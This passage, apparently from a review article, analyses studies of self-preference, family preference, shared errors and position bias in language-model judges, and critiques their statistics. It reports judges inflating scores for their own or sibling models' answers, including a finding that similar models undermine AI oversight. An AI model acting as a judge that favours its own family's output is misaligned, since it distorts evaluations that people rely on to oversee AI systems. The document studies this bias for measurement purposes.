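They start from a common definition of bias, which is how often the judge picks its own answer minus how often its own answer is really better. Call the second of these the judge's accuracy. The deserved rate is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is better (a different figure from the deserved share above). The judge's total rate of picking itself is then

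$$\text{accuracy} \times \text{deserved rate} + (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{harmful rate}$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{bias} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{harmful rate} - \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{deserved rate})$$

The first term covers cases where the judge gave credit to its own answer although that answer was wrong, and the second covers cases where its own answer was correct but it didn't give credit.

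Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs. It picks itself in 63 of those 70, a deserved rate of 90%, and in 18 of the other 30, a harmful rate of 60%. In total it picks itself 81 times when it should have done so 70 times, so the bias is 11 points. The formula gives the same result:

$$0.3 \times 0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.18 - 0.07 = 0.11$$

Like the gold-judge score, this measure counts poor judgement as bias. A judge that chooses at random has a bias of 20 points if its own answers are better in 30 of 100 pairs, and −20 points if they are better in 70.

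Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on the harmful rate, the only source of unearned credit. But the coin has a harmful rate of 50%, so a high rate doesn't prove self-preference either. To find out how much of the rate depends on authorship, they need to know how the same judge treats other models' mistakes.

Their control works by substitution. Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The judge answered 398, and an opponent gave the right answer, 408. The judge compares the two and gives its own answer a probability of 60%. The researchers then find another model that also got the question wrong, with 418, say, and have the judge compare that answer with the same 408. If it gives the stranger's wrong answer 50%, only 10 of the original 60 points are specific to its own text:

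$$\text{excess} = P(\text{own wrong answer beats the right one}) - P(\text{another's wrong answer beats the right one})$$

If several models got the question wrong, the researchers average over those models. For tasks without an answer key, "wrong" means worse than the opponent's answer according to a quality standard.

### What was left of earlier findings

The team applied this control to the data or designs of four earlier studies: the study with checkable questions, the gold-judge study, the study of synonym swaps in answers to reading questions, and the study of news summaries by Panickssery and colleagues. Together they gave 37,448 pairs. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

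Individual results varied widely. The table shows the harmful rate, the excess over the control and the number of pairs in which the judge's own answer was worse. QuALITY is the set of reading questions, AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and CNN/DailyMail and XSum are sets of news articles.

| Judge | Task | Harmful rate (%) | Excess (points) | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
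| Gemma 2 27B | MATH500 | 42.7 | 1.4 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY | 33.5 | −7.6 | 2,341 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY | 35.3 | 6.5 | 2,146 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 22.9 | 324 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/DailyMail | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSum | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

The smallest Qwen model behaved much like the coin in the example above. It gave about half of its vote to worse answers, whether they were its own or another model's, so it showed no self-preference.

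Qwen 72B shows the clearest remaining self-preference on maths. It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1%, compared with 34.1% for other models' wrong answers, and the difference was positive against all six opponents with data. But this result is based on only 20 pairs, some of which may involve the same problem with different opponents. Its harmful rate is also much lower here than the 86.2% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same task, because Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over pairs instead of giving each opponent equal weight.

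The control also confirms that weak opponents inflate the harmful rate. When the right answer came from Mistral 7B, Qwen 72B chose its own wrong answer 99.6% of the time, but it also chose other models' wrong answers about 95% of the time. On MMLU, when the right answers came from Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own wrong answers 88.9% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often.

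The result reversed on news summaries from CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4's preference for its own inferior summaries was 49.2%, compared with about 67% for other models' inferior summaries. The substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are all newer than GPT-4. Their summaries had lost to the same opponent as GPT-4's, but could still have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have preferred them for that reason, so the result doesn't show that it dislikes its own writing.

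The excess was significantly above zero in 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task, and at or below zero in 21. In the other five it was positive but could have been due to chance.

### What the 89.6% means

The paper's headline figure is that 89.6% of measured self-preference disappears, but its summaries describe this figure in incompatible ways. The abstract of the first version, from January 2026, describes it as a possible reduction in "measurement error". The latest abstract reads as though the findings that remained after the control covered 89.6% of self-preference, which is nearly the opposite. A summary for general readers on the ICML website describes it as the share of reported instances in which true self-preference was absent.

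As the body of the paper correctly explains, judges' difficulty with hard questions accounts for 89.6% of the harmful rate on average, and the remaining 10.4% exceeds the control. One can reproduce these figures from the published results by averaging the percentage change for each judge and task, excluding the four news results.

A plain average gives the 20 maths pairs from Qwen 72B the same weight as the 2,341 reading pairs from Llama 3.1 8B, and it counts negative results as reductions of more than 100%. If negative results count as zero, about 15% of the harmful rate remains. Weighting each result by its number of pairs leaves about 6%. Under any of these methods, most of the harmful rate is unrelated to the judge's own text.

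However, the percentage makes the remaining effect sound smaller than it is. A judge that chose at random would have a harmful rate of 50% without any bias. If a judge picks its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50% of the time, the calculation attributes 83% of its self-preference to other causes, yet the judge still favours itself by 10 points. The difference in points is more informative than the percentage because 10 points could decide a close contest between two models.

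### Larger models and reasoning under the control

The control changes which judges appear most biased. In the table below, the harmful rate on AlpacaEval falls as Qwen 2.5 models get larger, but the excess rises.

| Size (parameters) | AlpacaEval, harmful rate (%) | AlpacaEval, excess (points) | MMLU, harmful rate (%) | MMLU, excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8 | −0.2 | – | – |
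| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 | – | – |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 | 53.9 | 2.8 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 | 52.8 | 10.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 | 60.0 | 12.9 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 | 67.6 | 17.1 |
| 72 billion | – | – | 62.0 | 19.3 |

This helps explain why the gold-judge study and the résumé study differed on whether larger models are more biased. The smallest models looked biased on AlpacaEval mainly because they judged badly. Similarly, on the programming tasks, Qwen 72B had one of the lowest harmful rates of the eleven judges (25.8%) but the largest excess (10.3 points).

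Some of this trend may be artificial. A very weak model can't tell two answers apart, so it shows no preference for its own. A strong model has few equals, so most of its substitutes are weaker models. When both solutions are wrong, the strong model's may contain a single slip while the substitute's goes wrong from the first line. In that case, the strong model is right to prefer its own.

Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by using only the two substitute models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Averaged over the three checkable tasks, the excess fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points for Qwen 72B, from 11.6 to 3.9 for Qwen 32B and from 4.4 to 2.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. Only Qwen 72B's excess was still more than two standard errors above zero, roughly the usual threshold for significance. The team considers its results robust to the choice of substitutes, but this check removes much of the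 excess that remained for the large models after the main analysis.

The benefit of reasoning also looks less certain under the control. For the same five judges, short reasoning lowered the average excess from 12.8 points to 2.7 on MMLU and from 4.8 to 2.1 on the programming tasks. On MATH500 the excess rose from 2.1 to 8.5, mainly because of two Qwen models. The team calls the evidence for reasoning inconsistent. The conditions with and without reasoning also covered very different numbers of pairs. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had 50 pairs on MATH500 without reasoning and 176 with it. Part of each change may therefore come from the choice of questions.

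### Does the control isolate self-preference?

Judges can repeat their own mistakes, as the study with synonym swaps illustrated. If a judge sticks to its wrong answer B but rejects another author's wrong answer C, the control will record an excess preference for its own answers that has nothing to do with authorship.

To rule this out, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen 72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, Qwen 32B's stayed at about 12, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. These results are the best evidence in the paper that some judges favour their own text for reasons beyond agreeing with its conclusion. The cause could be self-recognition, familiar wording or a line of argument that persuades the judge, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

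This check is still rough, because the paper doesn't combine it with the check for similar accuracy, so a substitute with the same answer could still be less well argued. The starting figures also don't match the main results for every model. Gemma 2 27B starts at −6.8 points in this analysis, although its excess was positive on all three tasks in the main analysis.

If a judge also favoured substitutes from its own model family, this could hide its self-preference. The team repeated the analysis without those substitutes, and the results hardly changed.

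A further argument in the paper concerns uncertainty. If a judge gives its own answer a probability p, the entropy of its vote is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when the judge is undecided and 0 when it is certain. Across experiments, a judge's average entropy on its own wrong answers correlated strongly (0.85) with its entropy on wrong answers written by others. The team takes this as a sign that judges are uncertain more because the questions are difficult than because of who wrote the answers. But entropy doesn't show which answer the judge favors. A judge that gives its own answer a probability of 90% and a judge that gives it 10% both have an entropy of 0.47, so similar entropies are compatible with strong self-preference.

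The results for open-ended tasks depend on labels from other models. For instructions, truthfulness and translation, the labels came from the three gold judges of the earlier study, and for news summaries from GPT-5. Agreement between pairs of gold judges was 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance, but models can agree because they have similar preferences. A judge may also have different standards for a good answer than the gold judges do. Its own answers will then fit its standards better than a substitute's do, and the control will count the difference as self-preference. The large excess of Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval is therefore weaker evidence of bias than a similar excess on MMLU would be.

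### A shared liking for AI text cancels out

In all of these comparisons, both the substitutes and the answers they replace are AI-written, so any general preference the judge has for AI text affects both terms of the subtraction.

Suppose a judge compares its own news summaries with better ones by journalists, and picks its own 80% of the time. Researchers then replace its summaries with another model's, and the judge still picks the AI summaries 80% of the time. The excess is zero, which correctly indicates no self-preference, but the judge has still preferred worse AI summaries to the journalists' in most cases.

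News summaries were the only task in the re-analysis where people wrote some of the competing answers. In the original experiment, Panickssery and colleagues found that all three judges favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. Since the substitutes were also models, the re-analysis can't show whether this stronger preference came from a general preference for AI text, better summaries or something else.

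The finding that 90% of self-preference disappears is therefore no reason to doubt the AI-for-AI preference that Laurito and colleagues reported. Żatuchin's analysis of the same product, paper and film choices showed that the two are compatible.

The method could measure AI-for-AI preference if the substitutes were wrong answers written by people, for example by students who made the same mistake as the model on the same maths problem. If a judge preferred the model's version to the student's when both reached the same wrong number, the correctness of the answer couldn't explain the preference, though the clarity of the working still might.

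### Twenty models and answers of equal quality

Most of the judges in these two studies are small or old. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast, on 100 tasks from AlpacaEval. These tasks have no answer key, so GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points.

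Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones by other models, and a choice counted only if the judge made it in both orders. The team compared this with the judge's behaviour on pairs by two other models, with one of the two answers designated as the target:

$$\text{self-preference} = P(\text{picks own answer twice}) - P(\text{picks the target answer twice})$$

Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a difference of 31 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a difference of 23 points. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in only 19.3% of pairs, a difference of −23 points.

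Judges that could recognise the better answer were often still biased. When two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points, 13 models picked the better one at least 80% of the time. Of those 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others and three were close to neutral. There was also no clear relation between the quality of a model's own answers and its self-preference.

Yang and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their introduction that stronger models often have a larger bias. The 13 capable judges all scored between 81% and 87% on a test of 100 pairs, a range too narrow to show a trend. The bias did grow with model size within the Qwen and Llama families. That growth may be real, but it doesn't carry over to a comparison of models from different developers.

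The team also meant the baseline in this study to subtract any general taste for a style, but it removes less than they believe. It contains all ordered pairs of other models' answers, so each answer in a pair is the target equally often. If the judge consistently prefers one of the two, it picks the target exactly half the time. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever style it likes. A judge that likes bulleted lists and also writes them will get a high self-preference score, even if it likes other models' lists just as much. Roytburg and colleagues avoid this particular problem when the substitute is written in the same style, because they keep the opponent fixed.

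Answers with equal scores are also only approximately equal in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin that defines equal quality. If a usually strong model ties with a usually weak one, the strong model's answer was probably scored a little too low and is slightly better. A strong judge that picks its own answer in such pairs may be right more often than not. As a check, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality, and their groups agreed with the scores for 79.8% of pairs.

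These problems make it hard to say how large any one model's bias is, but they don't explain why the capable judges differ so much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LongCat passed the test of judgement with similar scores, 84% and 87%, but had opposite biases.

In a test on four of the models that favoured themselves, asking for reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias and sometimes raised it slightly. A more successful prompt had the judge choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority vote deciding the verdict. This lowered self-preference by 31.5% on average, though much of that came from LongCat's 69.9% drop.

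The comparisons also mix opponents from the judge's own model family with opponents from other developers. DeepSeek-V3.2 competed against two other DeepSeek models and 17 models by other companies. If it favoured the style of the whole family, it would have been less likely to pick its own answer over another DeepSeek model's, and its score would understate how much it favoured DeepSeek text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a model's preference for its own text from a preference for its family's.

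## A panel in which every model family judges every other

To measure family preference on its own, researchers have to stop judges from scoring their own text. Awuni and colleagues did this with four families of models that anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts from three public test sets, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so each judge gave 12 verdicts per prompt, for a total of 9,312 across the panel.

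The team counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the scores from the two orders. If a judge picked a different answer each time, both answers got 0.5. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers.

### Separating bias from ability

A simple test for bias compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge's support was 62.0% for Qwen's answers and averaged 46.0% for the other families' answers, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge's support was 49.7% for Yi's answers and 50.1% for the others'. By this test, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair.

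However, Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest, so even a fair judge would have given Qwen more support than the rest and Yi less. Awuni and colleagues therefore looked at how the other three judges had scored the same answers, which was 54.4% for Qwen and 42.1% for Yi. The Qwen and Yi judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 percentage points higher than the other judges did.

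The algebra shows what went wrong with the first comparison. The support that judge j gives family c has three parts:

$$\text{support}(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here b is how far the family does better or worse than average with all the judges, and γ is the extra support from this particular judge. For a judge's own family f, the two comparisons come to

$$\text{obvious gap} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff}), \qquad \text{corrected lift} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

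Qwen has a b of 0.063 and a γ of 0.057, so the obvious gap is 0.160 and the corrected lift is 0.076. Yi has the same γ, but its b is −0.060, which cancels almost all of it.

| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Obvious gap (points) | Corrected lift (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
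| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

Across the four families, the obvious gap had a correlation of 0.95 with ability, as estimated from wins and losses, while the corrected lift had a correlation of −0.24 with ability. Four points are very few for a correlation, but the formula explains why the first one is high.

The average lift was 6.7 points. It ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across the 72 variants of the analysis that the team tried, and removing the Qwen judge reduced the average to 3.7. When one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of the comparisons came out differently than they did with a balanced panel.

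Each family supplied a large and a small model. The large models judged the answers in the main experiment, and the small ones judged the same answers in a replication, where the average lift was 6.6 points. The paper states that no judge scored its own output, but it doesn't say which models wrote the answers. If either set of judges wrote them, one of these two results includes some self-preference.

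### The same comparison with newer models

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, also compared how different judges ranked the same answer, using much newer models. They took 620 questions from practising American doctors and had eight models answer them, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places.

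Here too, how often a model ranks its own answer above a rival's is a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 did so in 99.4% of comparisons and Qwen 3.8 27B in 18.8%, but the other judges also thought that Opus wrote the best answers and Qwen 3.8 the worst. Both models ranked their own answers less than one place higher than the other judges did.

Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each judge's own answers, so Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate family preference from self-preference. For the averages, though, a little algebra can. Let s be the number of places by which judges promote their own answers, and t the number by which they promote those of the other model in their family, both compared with judges from other families. One of the seven outside judges in the first figure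 belongs to the same family, so

$$s - \frac{t}{7} = 1.22, \qquad \frac{s + t}{2} = 1.27$$

This gives about 1.39 places for s and 1.16 for t. The models promoted their sibling's answers almost as much as their own, so most of what looks like self-preference in this study is family preference. The family preference may still reflect a shared and defensible view of what makes a good medical answer. The doctors' blind review was unfinished when the paper appeared, so there is no human standard yet.

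### Differences between the judges

The correction by Awuni and colleagues removes differences in ability between the writers. It doesn't remove differences in skill between the judges.

If the Yi judge couldn't tell good answers from bad ones and picked at random, it would give Yi's answers a 50% win rate. The other judges would still give them 42.1%, so the corrected lift would be 7.9 points without any bias. The real Yi judge gave them 49.7%, so its lift is about what random picking would produce. For the Gemma judge, random picking would produce 4.1 of the 8.4 points.

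Qwen has the opposite problem, because its judge changed its verdict least often when the answers switched order. A consistent judge gives a strong family more support than less consistent judges do, even if they all have the same preferences.

Llama's lift is the least affected by judges' skill, because the other judges rated its answers close to average, where skill makes little difference. It is also the smallest lift, at 3.4 points. The panel probably shows a family preference, but 6.7 points may be too high an estimate.

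Spiliopoulou and colleagues handle this problem better. Their regression estimates how closely each judge's scores follow human ratings before it measures any bonus. In their data, GPT-4o and the Claude judges still gave a bonus to other models from their own families.

### Human labels that couldn't change the result

Awuni and colleagues also had three researchers with graduate training in language technology compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one researcher under quality rules it had set in advance. The other two made the same judgment on 266 pairs (66.5%), an agreement of only 0.48 after correcting for chance.

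The team then added these agreed labels to a regression that predicts a judge's support. The coefficient for judge and writer belonging to the same family rose from 0.370 to 0.382, which the team took as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect.

But this check could hardly have failed. All four judges read the same pairs, and the human label for a pair is the same whichever judge reads it. The label therefore can't correlate with whether the judge and the writer share a family, and even perfect labels would have left the coefficient about where it was, though adding a useful predictor tends to raise it slightly in this kind of regression. The same applies to the controls for the writers' ability and the length of the answers. The design protects the result against differences in quality, because every judge read the same answers.

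Only something that differs from judge to judge can explain the lift. The team tested two such things, similarity of style and predictability.

To control for style, the team used a general-purpose program to turn texts into vectors and measured how close the candidate's vectors were to the judge's. This similarity had no detectable effect on support (p = 0.91). However, such vectors mostly capture meaning and overall manner, and the team notes that they don't single out features such as markdown, lists or hedging. If Qwen models share a preference for short bulleted answers, this control could easily have missed it.

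*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone, however many, can't separate a text's quality from a judge's taste in presentation. Researchers also need some trusted labels or control over how the texts look. The panel of four families can therefore show that the Qwen judge favors Qwen's answers more than the other judges do, but it can't show which judge is right.

### What the 61% means

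Predictability had a much larger effect. Text from a judge's own family is easier for it to predict, so the familiarity hypothesis implies a family preference. For each answer, Awuni and colleagues calculated the average log-probability that the judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters, then added the difference between the two answers to the regression. The family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds by about 35% before the adjustment and about 12% after it. The remaining effect was significant (p = 0.006).

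Familiarity may cause less than 61% of family preference, because training can make a judge both better at predicting a style and more inclined to prefer it. If Qwen models tend to end their answers with a short summary, and Qwen judges reward that, adding predictability to the regression would shrink the family coefficient even though the judges were responding to the summaries.

The true share could also be higher than 61%, because the first 400 characters only roughly indicate how familiar a whole answer is, and a better measure might have removed more of the coefficient. The ratio also isn't an exact share, because adding a predictor to a logistic regression changes the scale of the other coefficients.

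The team calls the 61% descriptive. It still narrows the possible explanations, because whatever produces most of the family preference in this panel tends to go along with predictable text. Testing whether predictability itself matters would require changing it while keeping quality the same. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to do this with short stories but couldn't.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

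Models from one family may also favour each other because they make the same mistakes, which is a separate cause from style. These shared mistakes can extend well beyond the family.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, including the same wrong answer. Accurate models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance:

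$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For example, suppose two models each answer half of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right 25% of the time, and they would give the same wrong answer another 8% of the time, so chance agreement is 33%. If they agree on 60% of the questions, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.4.

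The team then gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions without the answer options, and nine judges marked each reply right or wrong without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains much of this correlation, since more accurate models tend both to earn higher marks and to be more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

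The effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of two models. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the replies by Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. When the same two models answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which a program can check, Qwen 2.5 7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

Models that share mistakes probably also write alike, so this study can't show whether the judges responded to the mistakes or to the prose. Goel and colleagues make no claim about causes. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a test where prose could have no effect. It used the multiple-choice answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking other models, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated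 the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company.

Models often make the same mistakes. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A judge may therefore prefer a candidate's answer because it shares the candidate's mistake, not because of style or quality. This probably matters less for the results of Awuni and colleagues, because most of their prompts had no single right answer.

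Choosing a judge from another company helps only up to a point. Both studies found that the more accurate models are, the more their mistakes overlap, even across companies. Panels of judges are limited for the same reason. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that a majority vote of five verdicts from a small Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model kept making the same errors. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

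### When swapping the answers changes the winner

In the panel of four families, the order of the answers had a larger effect than model family. Across all judges, swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

One might put such reversals down to random error, since judges are bound to waver between two similar answers. But random error can't reverse more than half of the pairs. Suppose a judge prefers one of two answers and picks it with probability p each time, whatever the order. The verdict reverses if the judge picks the preferred answer in exactly one of the two orders:

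$$\text{reversal rate} = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

A judge that picks its preferred answer 90% of the time reverses 18% of its verdicts. The reversal rate peaks at 50%, when the judge is equally likely to pick either answer. If that likelihood varies from pair to pair, the overall rate is an average of rates of at most 50%, so it can't exceed 50% either.

A judge that follows position can go well above that. If it ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes whenever it picks the first place twice or the second place twice:

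$$\text{reversal rate} = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

Gemma's rate of 78.8% is consistent with a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time without reading either one (q ≈ 0.88). A q of 0.12 would fit equally well, but the panel as a whole favoured the first answer. Yi's 53.4% is weaker evidence, because the margin of error with 1,164 pairs is about three points.

A reversal rate below 50% doesn't show that a judge is free of position bias. A judge that decides 40% of pairs by position and gets the rest right has a reversal rate of 40%. A better test is to repeat the prompt in the same order and count how many verdicts change. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) did this with models that judge edited images. Swapping the images reversed 60.9% of a Qwen 3.5 judge's verdicts, while repeating the prompt reversed 10.5%.

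### What counterbalancing throws away

The panel's judges saw every pair in both orders, so favoring one position gave no family an advantage. But when a judge's choice changed with the order, both answers scored 0.5, which hid any family preference in that pair. In the AI–AI bias experiment, the same problem affected the measured preference for AI text.

Reversed verdicts can hide much of a judge's preference for its own family's answers. Gemma reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs. Each counted as half, so together they added 39.4 points to its support for its own family, regardless of what it thought of the answers. Its total support was 54.3%, so the other 21.2% of pairs must have contributed 14.9 points. Gemma's answers therefore got about 70% of the support in those pairs.

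That 70% is not a reliable measure of Gemma's real preference, because the pairs with stable verdicts are unusual. The same caution applies to the whole panel. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. About 45% of pairs were consistent, so removing the reversed pairs should by itself raise the lift to roughly 15 points. The rest of the increase presumably comes from a different mix of judges. The Qwen judge supplies more of the consistent pairs than Gemma does, and Qwen also wrote the strongest answers, so the result again partly reflects the difference in ability. The team reports the 21.1 only as a check.

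Counterbalancing loses very little when the goal is to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the first verdict matched the reference answer for 60% to 69% of stable pairs, depending on the judge. For pairs whose verdict reversed, it matched 47% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. The loss matters more in research on preferences, because a slight preference for one style is most likely to decide the verdict when the answers are otherwise close.

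### Position effects in current judges

The judges in the four-family panel date from 2024, and newer ones change their verdicts much less often when the order of the answers is swapped. Norman and colleagues measured this for 17 of the 21 judges in their audit. On ordinary chatbot questions, swapping the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on average, ranging from 3.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. On harder questions with a correct answer, the average was 17.3%. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on the chatbot questions to 25.3% on the harder ones, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The team had switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so these figures may not apply to judges that reason at length.

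Upgrading a judge doesn't always help. In the study by Yang, Hou and Yang, the smallest Qwen3 model reversed 32% of its verdicts. Four successive models from the Chinese company MiniMax reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%, with the newest at 14.7%.

The order of the answers hardly affects the newest judges' verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five current judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 439 pairs of answers. They also sent each prompt twice in the same order to measure how often verdicts changed without a swap. After subtracting those changes, they found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the current judges and at least 21 in 100 for two older ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

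In the same study, the team also found position bias in all eight of the typed decision models it tested, and the worst changed 24% of its verdicts. These models are a new type of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text, which makes them much cheaper. Most are ordinary language models with further training, and the team couldn't tell which part of that change caused the bias.

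Some researchers read a judge's verdict from the probabilities for the first token of its reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that this exaggerated position bias in every condition they tested. Three Qwen3 judges didn't begin their replies with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, and forcing a verdict from the first token in those cases returned whichever answer was shown first.

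Low reversal rates may also depend on one answer in each pair being clearly better. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) made four judges pick a winner from pairs of news summaries that were alike in content and length. Reversal rates ranged from 24% to 53%, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. These judges were older than the ones Lukassen and colleagues used, so improvements in models may explain part of the difference.

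In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. Zarei and colleagues think that judges rely on position when they see little difference in quality. If so, position effects will be strongest in experiments where judges choose between two texts matched for quality.

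Forcing a choice makes this worse. When the team let judges answer "equal" and had them assess each criterion separately first, order-related disagreements fell by 44–65%. Some of that drop may come from pairs the judge now calls equal in both orders, which is reasonable for two nearly identical summaries.

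## Changing the author's name but not the text

In a label swap, the judge scores the same text under different stated authors, much as the Swedish hiring study changed only the applicant's name. The text and its quality stay the same, so any consistent change in the score must come from the label.

A label effect can be hard to interpret because the judge may not believe the label, especially if it fits the text badly. Responding to a label can also be reasonable, since a reader who can't check medical advice has some reason to care who gave it. But if the judge's only task is to rate the writing, the author's name shouldn't matter.

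### Six filenames for the same document

In 2026, leading economics journals began using an AI tool to check papers before publication. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Popov, an economist at Cardiff University, tested whether a filename could affect such checks.

He used four texts that he had written without AI: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and a section of a popular book. He picked them partly because they weren't very good, which left room for scores to rise. Each text had six filenames. One was "Document", and the other five added to it "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini".

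Three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the writing from 0 to 10. Each scored every version 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all. Popov registered his hypotheses in advance. The table, calculated from his published estimates, shows how each label changed the average score compared with the plain filename.

| Judge | "Sergey" | "Chen" | Own company's chatbot | Rival chatbots (average) |
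|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

The effects were small and didn't follow one pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini gave slightly lower scores to files with a chatbot's name, while Claude gave them higher scores. The judges didn't consistently give higher scores to their own company's label either. Gemini scored files with its own label 0.05 points higher than files with rivals' labels, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own 0.04 points lower and Claude scored its own 0.10 points lower.

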